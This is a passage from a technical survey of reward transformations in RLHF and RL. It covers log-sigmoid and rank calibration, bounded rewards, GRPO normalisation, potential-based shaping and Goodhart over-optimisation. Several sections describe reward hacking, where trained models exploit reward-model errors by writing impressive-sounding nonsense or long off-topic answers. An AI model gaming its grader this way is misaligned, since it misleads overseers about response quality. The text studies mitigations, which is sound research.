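A rescaling can also determine which response ranks highest when developers add several scores together. Suppose people would prefer response A to the reference 90% of the time for helpfulness and 90% for harmlessness. For response B, the figures are 45% and 99%. The raw Bradley–Terry scores have the same sum for both responses, because B's high harmlessness score makes up for its low helpfulness score. The log-sigmoid scores add up to the logarithm of the product of the two probabilities, and that product is 0.81 for A and about 0.45 for B. Training with β = 1 therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by about 1.8.

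If the two judgements are independent for a given response, the product is the probability that the response is good in both respects. Independence is a strong assumption because, for example, vagueness may make an answer seem both unhelpful and harmless.

The transformation can change how responses rank by their summed scores, and therefore which one a developer keeps. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it produced better trained models, and better responses when choosing the best of up to 191 samples, than the best weighted sum of raw scores did.

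Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take a similar concave curve from economics. Their transformation has an adjustable threshold, a steeper slope below it and diminishing returns above it. With the settings they selected, a harmlessness score h becomes

ln(1 + h) if h is above 0, and 2h otherwise

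Suppose one response scores −2 for harmlessness and 4 for helpfulness, and another scores 1 for both. Both raw totals are 2. Applying the transformation to only the harmlessness scores changes the totals to 0 and about 1.7, respectively.

They trained one copy of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with this change and another on the raw sum. A larger Gemma model, acting as judge, chose the first copy's responses in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons, excluding ties. Counting ties as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61%.

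Removing the extra slope below zero sharply reduced helpfulness because the model often dodged questions. Removing the diminishing returns slightly lowered harmlessness and slightly raised helpfulness. In this experiment, the benefit came mainly from penalizing low scores more heavily rather than from flattening high ones.

### Ranking a response among typical ones

Balashankar and colleagues calibrate each score by replacing it with the probability that the response beats a random response from the starting model to the same prompt, counting ties as half. This discards the sizes of the original scores and gives a value of 0.9 the same meaning on every prompt. The reward model's own scores are not comparable in this way. When the researchers scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts, the relation between score and rank varied considerably from prompt to prompt.

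Strictly increasing rescalings of the original score don't change the rank, so developers no longer have to choose among them. If no two responses tie, the ranks of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Z(x), which is normally hard to estimate, then equals β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates this exact value and builds its training method on it.

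Developers estimate the rank from a sample of responses. Balashankar and colleagues used 100 per prompt, and their error bound gives a 95% chance that every estimated rank for a prompt is within 0.14 of the true one. A response that beats all 100 gets a rank of 1 however much better it is, so training can't distinguish among such responses.

The rank is the right reward if the goal is to beat the starting model as often as possible with a single response, subject to the penalty. If users will see the best of several responses, the goal changes, because a poor response does little harm when a better one is likely to replace it. Balashankar and colleagues prove that, for any such selection procedure, some transformed reward makes ordinary penalised training produce the best model. They can compare transformations on simple artificial models and apply the best one to a real model when the procedure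 depends only on rank.

For the best of four responses, transforming the rank u into e^(10u) worked almost as well as the optimal transformation. This function rises more between ranks 0.9 and 1 than between 0 and 0.9. For the worst of four, the transformation was −e^(−10u), which rises more over the lowest tenth of the ranks than over all the others combined. The worst case matters for safety because an attacker can repeat a harmful request until one response complies.

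In tests on a larger PaLM 2 model, the method raised win rates over the best existing method by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries when the best of four responses was used, and by up to 5% on harmlessness when the worst of four was used. A larger model judged the responses, and it agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time.

The two curves bend in opposite directions, but both keep the responses in the same order. The better choice depends on what happens to the responses after training, which cannot be inferred from the reward model's scores.

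### Bounded rewards against reward hacking

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) transform the reward model's score to stop the language model from exploiting the reward model's errors. They argue that the reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then level off. They use σ(r − r_ref), where r is the score of the new response and r_ref is the score of a response from the starting model. This equals the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the new response to the reference. Unlike the log-sigmoid, it levels off at both ends.

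They trained Gemma2-2B for one pass through about 33,000 examples with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, compared the trained models with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0 and graded them out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The win rates in the table are adjusted for response length.

| Score used for training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
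|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Original score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Running average subtracted, then divided by the running standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled to run from the lowest score so far to the highest | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

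The model trained on the original score learned to write nonsense full of impressive words, or long responses that ignored the question. A model trained on a second dataset praised the beaches when asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas.

The second-best method avoided this collapse without a curve. It divides by the range of scores seen so far, which is a positive affine transformation at any given moment. But its win rate fell during a second pass through the data, while the centred sigmoid's stayed high. The log-sigmoid did poorly here, in contrast to Wang and colleagues' results, so the ranking of these methods depends on the training set-up.

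The penalised optimum also doesn't explain why limiting the reward helps. The penalty weight was only 0.005, so even a reward between 0 and 1 could multiply the odds between two responses by up to e²⁰⁰. The improvement must come from what happens before training reaches that optimum. Fu and colleagues attribute much of it to the critic, a network that PPO trains to predict returns and that learns badly when rewards are very large. They prove that when rewards are bounded, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². But they used γ = 0.999, which makes this bound a million, so the theorem explains little.

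Tests on other models and algorithms support their explanation about the critic. Under PPO, the original score eventually drove the win rate of a larger Gemma model to zero, while the sigmoid kept training stable. The sigmoid made less difference under GRPO, an algorithm without a critic. The win rate of Llama3.1-8B fell from 68% to 52% with the original score and ended near 62% with the sigmoid, although the score kept rising in both cases. With Qwen3-4B, the original score finished slightly ahead, 84% to 81%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best version a model reaches during training. Its main advantage is that it gives developers more time to stop training before the model deteriorates.

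### Designing the reward around the penalty

The penalty can keep a model from maximizing even a perfect reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives a politically slanted response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these at 1 and 2. With β = 1, training on the true values raises the neutral response's share to only 23%, for an average value of 1.23. Training on scores of 0 and 3 raises it to 69%, for an average value of 1.69.

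Among rewards between 0 and some limit B, the one that gives the highest average true value after penalised training is a step function. It gives 0 to responses below a threshold and B to responses above it, with a different threshold for each prompt. The best threshold equals the average true value that the resulting model achieves.

For the responses worth 0, 1 and 2, with β = 1 and B = 2, the threshold is about 1.68. The best rewards are therefore 0, 0 and 2, and the trained model's average value is about 1.68, compared with about 1.57 when the true scores are used as rewards. The best reward is only weakly increasing, because giving the two worse responses the same reward leaves the whole range to separate them from the best one.

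With a hard step, a small error near the threshold flips the reward from one extreme to the other. Wang, Lin and colleagues replace the step with a steep sigmoid around the threshold, which they estimate from ten sampled responses. They used this reward to steer language models during generation, without retraining them. In one test with Qwen3-8B, the average score was 2.95 without steering, 3.26 with the original score and 3.40 with the shaped one. GPT-4 rated responses steered by the shaped score at least as good as those steered by the original about 67% of the time.

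Simply capping the score was less reliable. With another steering method, the original score reached 3.10, the capped score 2.96 and the sigmoid 3.37. The cap removed distinctions among good responses without widening the gap between good and bad ones.

### Group normalisation

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) rescales the scores automatically. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm replaces each score rᵢ with

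Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give Aᵢ values of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If all the scores are equal, every Aᵢ is zero. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that adding a constant to all of a group's scores, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change the Aᵢ values.

Within one group, this is a positive affine transformation, but the scale and offset differ between groups. Scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 on another prompt also become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so a difference that may be noise in the reward model counts as much as a large one.

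In a group of two, GRPO gives the better response 1 and the worse one −1. Averaged over possible partners, a response's score is its probability of winning minus its probability of losing, which equals 2C − 1, where C is its rank among the current model's responses. GRPO with pairs therefore trains on a rank, much like the calibrated score in *InfAlign*, without explicitly calculating that rank. As groups grow, the mean and standard deviation stabilize, and the sizes of the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt affect the score again. *InfAlign* and GRPO performed similarly in Balashankar and colleagues' experiments.

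*GOPO* (2026) discards the gaps between scores in groups of any size. It gives the best response 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others equally between them in rank order. Five responses get 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, however far apart their original scores were.

Reweighting across prompts matters even when answers are only right or wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain that with large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes training maximise the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p, where p is the model's success rate on a prompt. This curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so very hard and very easy prompts get more weight. A small gain at a success rate of 5% counts about 2.3 times as much as the same gain at 50%.

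Suppose a change to the model raises success on a hard prompt from 5% to 8% but lowers it on another from 50% to 45%. Average success falls from 27.5% to 26.5%, but the GRPO objective rises, because the first change adds about 0.12 and the second subtracts only 0.10. The objective is therefore higher for the worse model, even though the normalised reward ranks the answers to each prompt correctly.

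Bay and Yearick calculated the effect of dividing by the standard deviation for 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates. The division raised very easy and very hard problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. This extra weight can be useful. In a simulated training run, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, a version that omits the division, stalled.

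The choice may also matter little in short runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy. Two runs without the division or a separate adjustment for length reached 52.9% and 54.4%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

Subtracting the group mean leaves the average direction of training unchanged, up to a constant factor, so it does not cause the reweighting. To rescale without reweighting prompts within a batch, designers can divide by one standard deviation for the whole batch, which *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) includes in its comparison. Other designers choose the weights deliberately. For example, *CurveRL* (2026) weights prompts by the rank of their success rates, so an increasing rescaling of those rates does not change the weights.

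### When the grader ranks responses wrongly

The best argument for flattening high scores is that reward models are least reliable at the high end. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's estimated preference for a response followed the judge's verdicts up to about 80%, then followed them less closely. Above that, a higher score is weak evidence of a better response, so it makes sense to give little extra reward for it.

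But a strictly increasing function can't correct a score that ranks responses in the wrong order. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. The starting model writes each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a spurious feature gives the third the highest score. The score looks reliable in ordinary samples because it ranks the two common responses correctly and the third rarely appears.

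Every strictly increasing rescaling leaves the third response, which is the worst, ranked highest. Limiting the reward can still reduce the harm in penalised training. If rewards lie between 0 and B, this training can't multiply the odds of one response against another by more than e^(B/β). With B and β both equal to 1, the odds of the worst response against the best rise from about 1 to 25 to at most 1 to 9. With β = 0.1, the multiplier can reach about 22,000, so the worst response could take almost all the probability. The limit doesn't help with best-of-N selection. A hundred attempts include the worst response 87% of the time, and the developer then keeps it under any of these rescalings.

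The limit also applies to excellent responses that deserve their high scores. Flattening therefore gives up some real improvement to protect against errors, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how often high scores are wrong. The comparisons used to train the reward model aren't enough to determine this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, stresses that a reward model can fit those comparisons well and still be a poor target for optimisation.

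Correcting the order of responses requires new information about the true reward. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) checks a small number of sampled responses against the true reward, for example on mathematics problems with known answers, and uses the results to adjust the weights with which it pools several models. Changing those weights can move a bad response below a good one, which rescaling a single score cannot do.

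## Why a reward that preserves the order can still change what is learned

The exact guarantees for reward changes concern the objective, not the policy an agent will have reached when training stops. In Montezuma's Revenge, cancelling the exploration bonus at the last step left the optimal policies unchanged, but the agent never scored a point. How much a reward change helps or hurts learning depends on the algorithm. The effect is known exactly for Q-learning, one of the simplest algorithms.

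### Shaping as a head start

Q-learning keeps a table of estimated action values Q(s, a). After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves, and the expression in brackets is the error. The table needs starting values, often zero. Wiewiora (2003) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping with a potential Φ has the same effect as leaving the reward unchanged and adding Φ(s) to the starting value of every action in s.

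The proof compares two learners that go through the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards and starts from Q₀(s, a). The other receives none and starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose that each entry has so far changed by the same amount, D(s, a), in both tables. On the next step, the error of the learner with shaping is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q₀(s′, a′) + D(s′, a′)) − Q₀(s, a) − D(s, a)

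and the error of the other learner is

r + γ max(Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + D(s′, a′)) − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − D(s, a)

Φ(s′) is the same for every next action a′, so it can move outside the maximum, where it is multiplied by γ to give γΦ(s′). The two errors are then equal, so both tables change by the same amount again. Neither table had changed at the start, so the changes stay equal throughout training.

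The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most agents choose actions using only the differences between the estimates for that state. They may always take the action with the highest estimate, or usually take it and otherwise act at random. Two such learners with the same experiences therefore have the same probability of taking any given action next.

A potential can therefore speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how good it is. For the delivery robot, the mistaken potential of −100 for the hall has the same effect as starting every estimate for the hall at −100. Suppose α is 0.1 and there is no discount. The first time the robot enters the hall, its estimate for entering falls from 0 to −10. If it can wait in the depot for no reward, it will then prefer to wait, and will enter the hall only when it explores at random. Making the quick delivery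 from the hall is worth 8, but the estimate for it starts at −100 and each attempt closes only a tenth of the remaining gap, so the estimate doesn't rise above zero until the 25th attempt.

Low starting values can do much more damage than this. Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent must find a goal. If the starting values are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic values in a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially.

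For a learner with a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values directly and leaving out the shaping rewards. This is harder with a neural network, where changing the estimate for one state also changes others. The two methods also stop being equivalent if the potential changes during training. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for equivalence unrealistically strict, because the two learners must see the same samples. This objection is weaker for Q-learning with a table, because learners that choose actions with the same probabilities are equally likely to have each experience. The paper also notes that shaping can provably speed up some learners that build a model of their environment.

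### Adding a constant to the potential

Adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state changes every complete return from a given start state by the same amount, but it can turn a reward for progress into a penalty. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a step raises the potential from 10 to 10.05. The shaping reward is 0.99 × 10.05 − 10, or about −0.05. If the designer subtracts 10 from both potentials, the same step earns about +0.05.

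Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out which constant helps. When all estimates still have the same starting value Q₀, the first update raises an action's estimate only if its reward, including shaping, is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. Steps that make progress should therefore earn more than this, and other steps less. If an ordinary step has a true reward of r, the designer can achieve this balance by choosing a constant that raises the shaping reward on every non-final step by

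b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

The test used a grid where a Q-learning agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite one. The potential depended on the distance to the goal, γ was 0.95, and the starting values were −1, 0 or 1. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if b matched the formula. Even a mismatch of 0.05 per step prevented this.

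The results were less reliable when every step had a reward of −1. With starting values of zero, the formula gives b = 1. This constant adds b/(1 − γ) = 20 to the reward for the last step of every episode, wherever it ends. In some runs, the agent learned the route very quickly. In others, it kept returning to a square where the 250-step time limit had once ended an episode, because it had received the large final reward there.

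The formula was also a useful guide for neural networks. The choice of b affected what they learned, even though the optimal policy was the same for every b. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it receives a reward of −1 per step. With the car's speed as the potential, only b = 0 and b = 1 led to policies that reliably reached the top. The best policies came from b = 1, which offsets the step reward. In Cart Pole, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright. Shaping with b of zero or less sped up learning there, while any positive b left performance close to zero.

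### Potential-based shaping on a running robot

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed. They compared the basic reward alone with two ways of adding guidance about body height, upright posture and joint positions. Direct shaping rewarded the robot at each step for being close to the desired values, while potential-based shaping rewarded it for getting closer to them.

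Over ten runs each, potential-based shaping gave marginally higher basic rewards and marginally faster learning than the other methods. Its clearer benefit was consistency, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the basic reward alone. Jeon and colleagues also varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. This made little difference to potential-based shaping, but large weights on direct shaping led the robot to satisfy the shaping terms at the expense of running. A heavy reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

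The experiment did not use the exact form of shaping. The robot's return had a discount factor of 0.99, but Jeon and colleagues left the discount out of the shaping rewards because training was faster and more stable without it. For a run that never ends, the discounted shaping rewards then add up to

(1 − γ)(Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …) − Φ(s₀)

Apart from the start term, this is the same as giving the robot a reward of 1% of the potential at every step. The guidance can therefore still change the best policy, but only weakly, which may partly explain why its weight mattered so little.

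The same formula applies to *MAPL*, by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which the shaping term is the whole reward. A language model compared trajectories of a simulated four-legged robot, a network learned from these comparisons to score each state, and the reward was the rise in score from one state to the next. If the robot never falls, these rewards rank policies from a given start state exactly as the scores would. But when the researchers used the scores directly as the reward, the robot learned more slowly and performed worse at the end. Because both rewards rank policies the same way, the difference must come from the learning process. Neither reward is guaranteed to match the designers' goal, because neither is built on a separate true reward.

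### Correct rankings that teach slowly

Language models usually learn by policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO. These methods raise the probability of responses that score above average and lower the probability of the rest. If the responses a model usually writes all have nearly the same score, their probabilities change only slightly, even if the scores rank them perfectly.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) relate training speed to reward variance, the spread of scores among the model's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long.

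An experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with another reward model standing in for the true reward. One proxy kept the true ranking of all responses but reduced the gaps between most of their rewards. Five others were ordinary learned reward models, which correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own responses. All had the same overall scale. The perfectly accurate proxy had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the learned ones, and training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.26.

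The advantage of the less accurate proxies may not last, because with longer training the true reward under them stopped rising sooner and could fall. The choice of proxy also depends on the model. Razin and colleagues prove that the same proxy can separate one model's usual responses well but give nearly equal scores to another's.

### How training gets stuck on mediocre responses

A large variance at the start doesn't prevent training from stalling later. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simple model that gives each response a number, its logit. The higher a response's logit, the more often the model writes it. If learning about one response has no direct effect on the logits of the others, policy gradient changes each logit at a rate of

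probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

A common response changes much faster than a rare one, because each response's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average. Suppose a model writes the best response (reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (reward 0.8) 50% of the time, and each of 49 bad ones (reward −1) 1% of the time. The average reward is then −0.08. The best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.08, or about 0.011, while the mediocre one's rises at 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44, about 40 times as fast. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the mediocre response's gain at first makes the best response even rarer.

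As the mediocre response becomes more probable, the average reward approaches 0.8. The best response is then only 0.2 above average and has a tiny probability, so its logit rises extremely slowly. The model will eventually shift to the best response, but this may take far more training than is practical.

Suppose the designer wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the same as the bad ones. The average reward falls to −0.98, and only the best response scores above it. The best response's logit rises and all the other logits fall, so training moves directly towards the best response. In simulations with these rewards, Shang and colleagues found that the stall under the true reward grew longer as the best response's initial probability fell.

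They also prove that the time lost can be arbitrarily long. If p is the best response's initial probability, training on the true reward takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13), while training on the erroneous reward takes at most a constant times 1/p. However, making the best response a million times less likely multiplies the proven lower bound on the ratio of these times by only about 2.9.

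This error helps even though it lowers the initial reward variance in the example from 0.81 to 0.04. The variance under the true reward starts high but falls sharply once the model almost always writes the mediocre response.

The designer can get this benefit without breaking the order. Scoring the mediocre response −0.99 keeps it above the bad ones but still below average, so its logit falls. A score of 0.99 also preserves the order but makes the stall worse, because once the mediocre response dominates, the best one is only 0.01 above average instead of 0.2.

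### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues classify errors in a proxy by their effect on how fast the true reward rises.

| Class | Error in the proxy | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad response scores higher than the best one | The model may learn the bad response |
| Harmful | A bad response gets a middling score and is more common than the best one | The model may stall on the bad response |
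| Benign | A response gets a wrong score that is below the starting model's average | The response generally gains no probability, which does no harm unless it is the best one |
| Benign | A response that the starting model almost never writes gets a wrong score | Training hardly changes, for a limited time |
| Beneficial | A mediocre response gets a low score and is more common than the best one | The model avoids stalling on the mediocre response |

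The proof that errors about rare responses are harmless holds only for a limited training time. It requires the response's initial probability to be exponentially small in the length of training, so an error that is harmless in a short run may cause harm in a long one.

The theory covers a single prompt and a model whose logits are linear in its parameters. It also assumes that training follows the exact expected gradient in tiny steps, although simulations with sampled responses showed similar stalls. The main theorem also assumes that the responses share nothing that would let the model generalise from one to another.

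Relaxing this last assumption can reverse the classification. If the mediocre and best responses are very similar, as a nearly correct proof and a correct one might be, learning the first also makes the second more likely. Scoring the mediocre response low then makes the best one harder to learn and can prevent the model from ever learning it. If the two responses have opposing features, the stall under the true reward is worse than in the main theorem and can be permanent.

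### Predicting the results of training

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which it scores the preferred response above the alternatives. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected responses score below the average for the language model's own responses to that prompt. Training is then unlikely to make the rejected responses more probable.

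In one experiment, four small language models were trained with each of 13 reward models, and another reward model was used as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. When each test case was also weighted by how likely the language model was to write the responses, the predictions did not consistently improve.

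The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward ranked 82.8% of the test cases correctly, the sixth-best result of the 13 reward models. It raised the true reward of OLMo-2-1B by 0.28, more than any other reward model did, but lowered the true reward of Llama-3.2-1B by 1.95, while the other 12 all raised it. Harm-aware accuracy, which takes the language model into account, did not reveal this failure either. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy for Llama was 85.0%, higher than that of four reward models that worked well.

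### When partial credit helps

Partial credit can cause the same problem. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each had two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. The true reward was 1 for following both instructions and 0 otherwise. The proxy gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, so it never ranked a partial success above a full one.

When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in only about half the runs. In the rest, it learned neither, because it rarely followed both at once and so had few rewarded examples to learn from. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both rewards usually worked.

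With some other pairs of instructions, however, partial credit taught both even though one was much easier, while the all-or-nothing reward failed. This tended to happen when there were almost no full successes at the start of training. The same was true of the video model on FlowFree, which also benefited from partial credit. For such cases, Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and others that began training with partial credit and later switched to the all-or-nothing reward. This worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

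Other researchers have looked for better ways to award partial credit. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) rewards a response for the share of checklist items it satisfies, as judged by a language model. This separates responses that would all score zero on a pass-or-fail test, but the paper acknowledges that the judge makes mistakes and that incomplete responses can earn reward. For code, *Beyond Binary* (2026) weights tests differently because some are harder to pass than others.

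### What depends on the learner

The stall depends partly on the training algorithm. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, change policy gradient so that the weight of each update depends on how much better than average an action is and how unlikely it was. For simple problems with a fixed set of actions, they prove that the time a limiting version of this method takes to escape a poor action grows only logarithmically as the better action becomes rarer. So with such an algorithm, scoring a mediocre response too low may bring little benefit.

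Such an error can also do harm if the designer is wrong about the starting model. Suppose the model in the earlier example can never write the best response. Training on the true reward would then lead it to the mediocre response, worth 0.8. With the mediocre response scored −1, every response it can write has the same score, so it learns nothing and its average true reward stays near −0.1. Before relying on such an error, a designer has to know what the model can already do, how its responses affect one another, which algorithm will train it and for how long.

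Exact potential-based shaping preserves the objective without any of this knowledge. But the designer still has to run the training to find out whether the potential speeds up learning or slows it down, as the hall's −100 does.

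## Approximate agreement and how it fails under optimisation

Most designers don't have a reward that expresses their goal, so they guess a proxy or fit one to data. The proxy's return matches the true return well on most trajectories and badly on a few. Training then favours the trajectories with the highest proxy returns, including some that rank high only because the proxy overestimates their true return. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

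### Why selection favours errors

Suppose a trajectory's proxy return G′ is its true return G plus an error E that is independent of G. A high G′ can come from a high G or from a lucky E, and usually comes from both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if G and E are normally distributed, a trajectory with proxy return g has an expected true return of

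mean of G + (g − mean of G′) · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E))

Here Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If G and E both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a trajectory with a proxy return of 3 has an expected true return of 1.5. If E has a standard deviation of 2 instead, the expected true return is 0.6.

The expected true return still rises with the proxy return, so errors of this kind make optimisation less effective but not harmful. The true return can fall only if the errors depend on it or follow a less well-behaved distribution.

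### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured such a fall in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the "true" score. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy, by keeping the best of n responses or by reinforcement learning. The true score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

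They describe the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

- Best of n: true gain = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: true gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n selection and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, best-of-n selection would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 responses, and the gain would fall to zero at d = 4.

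Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses. It correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better true scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping earlier, though the researchers warn this may depend on their settings.

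The models are old, but later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the true score. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline.

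Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much true reward a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected gain over the starting model is at most

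σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, under the independence assumption, carry no information about any others. A developer can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant response among those compared. The best of n normal draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, so if every response is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by only 38%.

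To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true score and trained small proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak true reward closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992), but log M fitted almost as well (0.990). Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. They recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The experiment used best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled responses, so it did not test the rule in a training run. It also did not use human judges.

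### The angle between two rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. It treats a reward function as a direction in the space of visit counts, so that the expected return measures how far a policy lies in that direction. The paper removes the part of each reward that no policy can affect, then measures the angle between the true reward and the proxy. This angle is a STARC distance, so it is 0 exactly when the two rewards order all policies the same way.

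Suppose the delivery robot divides a nine-hour shift between idling, quick deliveries and careful deliveries. The true rewards per hour are 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 1. The angle between them is 60 degrees. The robot starts by spending three hours on each activity.

| Stage of training | Idle hours | Quick hours | Careful hours | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
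| Start | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| No idle time left | 0 | 6 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Proxy fully optimised | 0 | 9 | 0 | 18 | 9 |

The fastest way to raise the proxy return is to replace idling with quick deliveries, which also raises the true return. Once the idle time is gone, the robot can raise the proxy return further only by giving up careful deliveries. In general, if the angle is below 90 degrees and the starting policy leaves room to move in every direction, the true return rises at first. Each time training reaches a limit of what is possible, it has to change direction, and the new direction may lower the true return.

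A designer who knows that the angle is at most θ can stop in time. The rule is to stop at policy πᵢ if the next step would satisfy

(J′(πᵢ₊₁) − J′(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖R′‖

J′ is the expected proxy return, η is the list of visit counts, R′ is the proxy reward without the part that no policy can affect, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The left side is the proxy return gained per unit of change in behaviour. For the robot, it is 1.41 while quick deliveries replace idling and 0.71 afterwards. The second value is below the 60-degree threshold of 1.22, so the designer stops when no idle time is left, at a true return of 12. If the left side falls steadily during training, the policy at this point has the highest worst-case true return of any policy reached.

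Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea on grids, trees and randomly generated environments, using random pairs of rewards and blends of the two. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were random, that figure is not an estimate for proxies that people design. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it halts training as soon as any reward within the angle θ might fall, even if the true one is still rising. If the designer underestimates θ, the rule can lose its protection entirely. Estimating the visit counts also takes a lot of resources in large environments.

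### Heavy-tailed errors

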